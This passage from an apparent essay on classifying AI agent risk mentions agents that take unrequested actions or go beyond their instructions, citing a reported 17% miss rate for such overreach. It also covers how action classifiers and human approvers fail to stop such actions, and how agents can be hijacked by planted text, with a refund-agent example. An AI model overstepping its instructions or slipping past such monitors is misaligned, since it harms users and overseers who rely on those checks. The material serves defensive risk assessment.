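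Expiry works best when the credentials lapse along with the class. An unused chatbot would then lose its access unless somebody asked for a renewal. I found no measurements of how well this works for agents, so the case for it rests on the arithmetic and on experience with other accounts.

**Per-action classification** rates each action when the agent requests it. Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions into three tiers. The first covers actions that only read and actions the user has specifically allowed. The second covers edits inside the project, which the user can undo. Actions in both tiers run immediately. A second model, the classifier, checks everything else. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might mislead it, or the tools' output, which might contain planted text.

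Anthropic reported at launch that the system blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in 10,000 real tool calls and missed 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the action as approved by the user. Anthropic has since strengthened the system. Its 89% block rate in the test with paid testers held steady in long sessions.

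Ordinary users find it harder to set the rules for such a system. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant that took seven actions nobody had requested. Some participants reviewed every action, some reviewed only those a model referred to them, and some wrote standing rules in advance.

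| Method | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| A model decides what to refer | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| Standing rules: allow, ask or never | 39.6% | 10.9 |

People chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, postponing the decision, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions referred back to them. The model had referred all seven of these actions to the second group, whose members approved 46% of them. A classifier can therefore identify an action that should be stopped and still fail to prevent it if an inattentive person makes the final decision.

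Yan also tested whether a model could sort tools by their consequences using only their names, descriptions and inputs. A rule that banned one type of action would have missed 14% of the tools it should have covered. When the model classified ten difficult tools repeatedly, it gave five of them different action labels in different runs. Such labels are a weak basis for a class, especially since the test didn't include deliberately misleading descriptions.

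### One update to the refund agent

Suppose the shop has fixed its credentials, and the refund agent is in the low class. The agent also has a courier's tool that looks up parcels. Ten days after the assessment, the courier adds an action that redirects a parcel to a new address, and the agent's existing token permits it. A stranger could now email the shop, claim to have moved house, and get someone else's parcel redirected. The agent should move to the moderate class until the shop blocks the new action.

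With a trigger, the shop's software compares the courier's tools with the approved list and disables the new one until a member of staff has checked it, so the stranger gets nothing. The trigger never fires if the software accepts new tools silently.

If classifications expire after 90 days, the agent keeps its old class for another 80 days. The next reviewer should then find the new action when listing what the courier token gives access to.

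Per-action classification has no effect until the agent first asks to redirect a parcel. The classifier should refer that request to staff, because a change of address is hard to reverse once the parcel has gone. The classifier may miss some requests, and a clerk may approve others.

The result is different if the courier keeps the same list of tools but changes what one of them does. For example, the agent could already add a delivery note, and the courier's drivers might begin to treat an address in the note as an instruction. The table compares both cases with two others.

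| Change | Trigger | 90-day expiry | Per-action check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The courier adds a redirect action | Stops it before first use, if the software compares tools | Finds it up to 80 days later | Probably stops it at first use |
| A delivery note can now redirect a parcel | Misses it | Finds it only if the reviewer tests the tool | Probably misses it, because the call looks familiar |
| A hijacked agent pays twenty refunds of 200 euros | Misses it, because nothing about the agent has changed | Misses it | Catches it only if it counts earlier refunds |
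| An unused agent still has a live key | Misses it | Ends the access, if the key lapses too | Has no action to check |

The shop should therefore set an expiry date for its credentials, block new tool actions until someone reviews them, and reserve per-action checks for payments, address changes and outgoing email. Regular test calls like those in *ProbeID* could help with the delivery note. In the paper's simulated attacks, where approved tools turned bad, these calls cut the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%.

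A fair comparison of the three remedies would need several hundred working agents from different companies. Researchers would randomly assign each agent one remedy, then introduce harmless versions of known changes, such as an extra write action, different behaviour under an unchanged definition, a token with broader permissions or a key left in a file. They would record how long each change went unnoticed, what the agent could have done in the meantime, how much staff time the remedy took and how much legitimate work it blocked. If triggers caught nearly all the changes within a day, expiry could be limited to a yearly clean-up of unused accounts. If most changes reached the agent without altering any definition or record, short expiry dates and per-action checks would be worth the staff time and blocked work.

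## Do raters agree, and do classes predict harm?

Triggers and expiry dates keep a class current, but they don't correct a class that was wrong from the start. In a working scheme, different raters should put the same agent in the same class, and agents in higher classes should later have more incidents or worse ones. Meeting one of these criteria does not guarantee meeting the other. For example, if the shop sorted its agents by the first letter of their names, every rater would agree, but the classes would not predict incidents.

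Researchers have run both checks on severity scores for ordinary software flaws, which have a much longer record than agents do.

### How far CVSS raters agree

*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 people who had been using CVSS at work for an average of six and a half years. The study randomly split them into two groups and asked each group to rate four known flaws with version 3.1. The analysis focused on three metrics that experienced raters had said cause arguments.

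| What the rater decides | Flaw | Split |
|---|---|---|
| Does the attack come over the network or locally? | Malicious web content in Google Chrome | About 70% network, 30% local |
| The same | Malformed PDF in Adobe Acrobat | About 60% local, 40% network |
| Does the victim have to take part? | Script hidden in a link | 76% yes |
| The same | Script stored on a web page | 58% yes |
| Does the harm cross into other systems? | Five different flaws | About 60% no, 40% yes, each time |

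With a 60–40 split, two raters picked at random agree 52% of the time, barely more often than two coins would.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants again rated two flaws they had rated before, mixed in with two new ones. Of these participants, 68% put at least one of the repeated flaws in a different severity band. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed band.

These figures overstate the disagreement over CVSS as a whole, because the researchers deliberately chose contentious metrics. Version 4 removes Scope, the worst of the three, but keeps user interaction, which alone can move the refund agent's base score from high to critical.

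Participants' accuracy depended on whether they consulted the CVSS documents while rating, not on their years of experience. About 30% had never read the documents. Wunder and colleagues conclude that the problem is more with the metrics than with the raters. This is a reason to classify agents using questions that a rater can settle by checking. For example, a rater can test in a minute whether the payments service rejects a refund of 201 euros, but the finance team and the engineers will probably disagree about whether the blast radius covers a department or the enterprise.

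There are already signs of similar trouble in schemes for agents. AgentRiskBOM's two formulas gave the same label to only 46% of agents, ARC's transaction example contradicts its own rubric, and two versions of AIVSS rate one weakness in the refund agent as medium and as critical. But these are comparisons of formulas and documents. A proper test would have several people rate the same agents without talking to one another, and would correct for luck. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

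κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement matters most for strict schemes. If two raters each put 90% of agents in the top class and the rest in the next one, they will agree on 82% by chance. An observed agreement of 85% then gives a kappa of only 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

### Cox's case against risk matrices

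Raters who agree can still reach the wrong class if the scheme combines their answers badly. Many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that such a grid can put the smaller of two risks in the higher class.

Suppose the shop uses a simple grid. The chance of an incident counts as high if it is above 50% a year, and the loss counts as high if it is above 50,000 euros. An agent is in the high class if both are high, the medium class if only one is, and the low class if neither is. The figures below are invented.

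| | Chance in a year | Loss | Class | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | 40% | 35,000 euros | Low | 14,000 euros |
| Drafting agent | 70% | 5,000 euros | Medium | 3,500 euros |

The refund agent has four times the risk but gets the lower class. This could easily happen, because a careful shop would run the refund agent on the model that best resists planted text and use a cheaper one for the drafting agent. The agent that can lose more would then also fail less often.

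That inverse relation is what breaks the matrix. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, set out Cox's general example, in which likelihood falls by as much as severity rises. With s for the loss as a share of 100,000 euros, both of the shop's agents fit the line:

likelihood = 0.75 − s

An agent on this line is in the low class only if s is between 0.25 and 0.5, so its expected loss is at least 0.25 × 0.5 × 100,000 = 12,500 euros. Every agent in the medium class has a smaller expected loss than that. The matrix therefore ranks every low agent below every medium agent, which is always the wrong order, while tossing a coin would get half of the comparisons right. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases.

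Real data gave a milder result. Vatanpour and colleagues built a larger matrix for twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit. The more severe infections were indeed rarer (a correlation of −0.81), but the matrix ranked the classes of the actual infections correctly. The researchers reproduced Cox's error only after adding invented cases from a curve fitted to the data. They also confirmed his complaint that a single class can hold very different risks, since the largest risk in their low class was a thousand times the smallest.

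Cox also derived rules for designing risk matrices that avoid the worst errors. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that no cell in the lowest-likelihood row may be in the top class, because the likelihood there could be almost zero. In a three-by-three grid, that whole row has to be in the bottom class.

For agents, this rule conflicts with the high-water mark. It would put the payroll agent, which can move a month's wages but reads only internal records, in the lowest class. But the proof works only if likelihoods can shrink towards zero, and agents make damaging mistakes even when no outsider can reach them. Suppose a high-impact agent can lose at least 100 times as much as a low-impact one, and the best-protected agent fails at least a fiftieth as often as the worst-protected. The high-impact agent then always has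 the larger expected loss, so the high-water mark ranks the two correctly. The shop can help meet this condition by defining its impact levels in euros and customer records, with wide gaps between them.

### Severity scores and real attacks

The best evidence on prediction comes from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a machine-learning model that estimates the chance that attackers will try to exploit a software flaw in the next 30 days. Its developers judge a repair policy by its coverage, which is the share of exploited flaws that the policy would have fixed, and its efficiency, which is the share of fixed flaws that attackers were exploiting.

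*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) tested the third version of EPSS on attacks recorded in December 2022, using a model trained only on earlier data. Fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more would have covered 82.1% of the exploited flaws, but a company would have had to fix 58.1% of all published flaws, about 110,000. With EPSS, a company could have reached the same coverage by fixing 7.3% of published flaws, just under 14,000.

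The fourth version of EPSS gave similar results. *Introducing EPSS v4*, by Empirical Security, which develops the model, reports that the CVSS rule meant fixing 50.7% of flaws to cover 74.6% of the exploited ones, and only about 6% of the fixed flaws were under attack. EPSS achieved roughly the same coverage by fixing 6% of flaws, 47% of which were under attack. The CVSS rule still beat chance, since fixing a random half of all flaws would have covered about half of the exploited ones. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a further gain in June 2026, from 0.514 to 0.633 on a scale where a random guess scores about 0.025 and a perfect model scores 1.

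An independent study, *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025), found weaker support for EPSS. It checked the earlier scores of all 1,226 flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. Only 19.9% had ever scored 0.5 or more before CISA listed them, and 22.4% had no score by then.

The two findings conflict less than they appear to. A flaw with a 10% chance of attack in the next month is far more urgent than the average flaw, yet its EPSS score is well below 0.5. The policy that required fixing only 7.3% of flaws used a threshold of 0.088. CISA's catalogue is also small and selective, and held just 5.9% of the flaws that sensors detected under attack in December 2022. EPSS therefore seems good at ranking flaws but poor at predicting particular attacks, so a company that waits for a high score will often act too late.

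Koscinski and colleagues also compared EPSS, CVSS, SSVC and a fourth system on 600 Microsoft flaws. The systems agreed about as much as they would by chance, and only five flaws appeared in the top 100 of all four. In *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026) applied four systems to a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power grid network attacked in 2015 and also found strong disagreement. The systems disagree partly because they measure different things. CVSS rates how bad an attack would be, and its maintainers warn against reading it as a measure of risk. EPSS counts any recorded attempt to exploit a flaw, even a failed one. Neither result shows whether flaws with higher scores do more harm.

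A company could not apply EPSS to its agents unchanged. The model works because thousands of organisations run the same flawed program, so attacks on some of them help predict attacks on the rest. There is only one copy of the shop's refund agent, so a model for agents would have to learn from features that many agents share, such as what their credentials give access to and who can write the text they read. The records it learns from would have to include those features.

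### OWASP's vote and the incident record

OWASP took a step towards such evidence in August 2026 with a new edition of its top ten for language-model applications. Earlier editions rested on practitioners' judgement, but OWASP (2026) describes this one as grounded in thousands of real incidents. Project founder Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs that the team collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail for classifiers to sort them by type of risk. According to summaries of the method, the practitioners' vote carries 75% of the weight and the incidents 25%.

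The vote and the incident record differed most strikingly over prompt injection. It kept first place, although it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. This is possible because of the weights. If both inputs run from 0 to 1, a risk with a perfect vote and no incidents scores 0.75, and a risk with the worst possible incident record would need a vote score above two thirds to overtake it.

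OWASP attributes the low count to teams working hard to stop injection, so that fewer clean exploits reach a public database. This is plausible, and it fits the low success rates of attacks on the best current models. But the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried injection, and the records are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

The incidents had a clearer effect on the ranking of misinformation, meaning false output that people or agents act on. It rose from ninth place to seventh, and Invicti, a security vendor, notes that it ranked far higher in the incident record than in the vote. Practitioners who focus on attackers may well underrate harm that involves no attacker.

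Other risks moved further. Besides the rise of excessive agency, unbounded consumption (running up costs or overloading a service) climbed from tenth to sixth, and improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth. These moves are harder to attribute to the data because practitioners' views had changed too. Accounts differ on where the vote and the record matched best. Infosecurity Magazine reports a close match for sensitive information disclosure, while a sponsor quoted in OWASP's launch announcement (2026) names excessive agency.

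Like OWASP's agentic list, the new edition ranks types of risk, so it cannot show which of two agents is riskier.

### What incident records leave out

Testing whether a class predicts harm requires knowing what the failed agent could do. Kumar and colleagues found when compiling their registry that public records rarely include this. In *CORTEX*, Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025) used more than 1,200 incidents to build a risk score for AI systems. They note that the AI Incident Database and AVID, a similar collection, describe incidents in detail but don't score them in a structured way. OWASP's classifiers also had to set aside 1,075 records, 14% of the total, for lack of detail.

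A useful entry would be short. It would list the agent's tools, the operations each credential permitted, who could write text that the agent read, and which actions needed approval. It would also give the loss in money and records and whether it could be reversed. Most of the details about the agent's setup could come from a document like AgentRiskBOM, if the company had filled one in before the incident. A record made afterwards may be less accurate, because people tend to remember the approval settings they meant to have instead of the ones they had.

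Even with better entries, an incident database would cover only failures, so it could not show how often agents in each class fail. Suppose companies run 2,000 low-class agents and 100 high-class ones, and a database holds 60 incidents from the low class and 30 from the high class. The incident rates are 3% and 30%, but the raw counts make the low class look riskier. Insurers could help because they question every client before selling cover, including the many who never claim, and they learn the size of the loss when a client claims. To test the five views, an insurer would have to ask about each agent's credentials and approvals on the application form and keep the answers with the claims records.

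### A study that would compare the five views

A fair test would enrol working agents from many companies, rate each one under all five views, seal the ratings and wait a year. Two thousand agents would be a reasonable start. The steps could run as follows:

1. Engineers record each agent's tools, data sources, approval settings and safeguards, and read its permissions from the services that accept its credentials.
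2. Raters classify the agents. Nobody rates the same agent under two views, so that one answer cannot influence another. A second rater repeats 200 agents under every view, which gives a kappa for each.
3. The person who built each agent also guesses how risky it is compared with the company's other agents. A scheme that cannot beat this guess isn't worth the paperwork.
4. For twelve months, companies report losses, leaked records, unauthorised changes and blocked attempts. Investigators who have not seen the ratings judge how serious each one was.
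5. Analysts take the 200 agents that each view ranks as riskiest and work out what share of all incidents, and of all losses, came from them.

Step 5 holds the amount of work constant, as in the EPSS comparisons. Otherwise, a scheme could cover every incident by putting every agent in the top class. If a view ties 1,500 agents at the top, the analysts would draw 200 of them at random, and the view would score lower as a result. They should report incidents and losses separately, because a single enormous loss could otherwise decide the result.

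Each view also makes a prediction that could fail.

| Basis of the class | Rating to record | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Impact and exposure | FIPS 199 level and SSVC exposure | At equal impact, agents open to outsiders fail no more often than closed ones |
| Scored weaknesses | Highest AIVSS score | Agents with no known flaw lose as much as agents with several |
| Autonomy | Feng's level, with staff as the user | At equal reach, unattended agents lose no more than supervised ones |
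| Reach | Records and euros within reach | Agents that reach far more lose no more |
| Combinations | Properties under the Rule of Two | At equal reach, agents with all three leak no more often than agents with two |

The hardest problem is that companies may respond to the classes. If they guard their high-class agents well, those agents may suffer few incidents, and a good scheme will look useless. OWASP explains the low injection count in the same way. The analysts should therefore compare agents with similar safeguards and count blocked attempts as well as losses. They could also have skilled attackers spend equal time on copies of a few hundred agents, with invented data, dummy credentials and the safeguards switched off. These tests would show what attackers can make each agent do, and monitoring the live agents would show how often anyone tries.

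Serious incidents may also be too rare to show whether classes predict harm. If 4% of high-class agents and 1% of low-class agents have one in a year, researchers need about 425 agents in each class for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing two views of how to classify agents requires a larger sample, because only the agents they classify differently help show which view predicts better. The sample should therefore deliberately include many such agents: payroll agents with wide reach and no known flaw, news agents that run unattended with access to nothing important, and refund agents, some whose payments service enforces the refund limit and others whose limit is stated only in the prompt.
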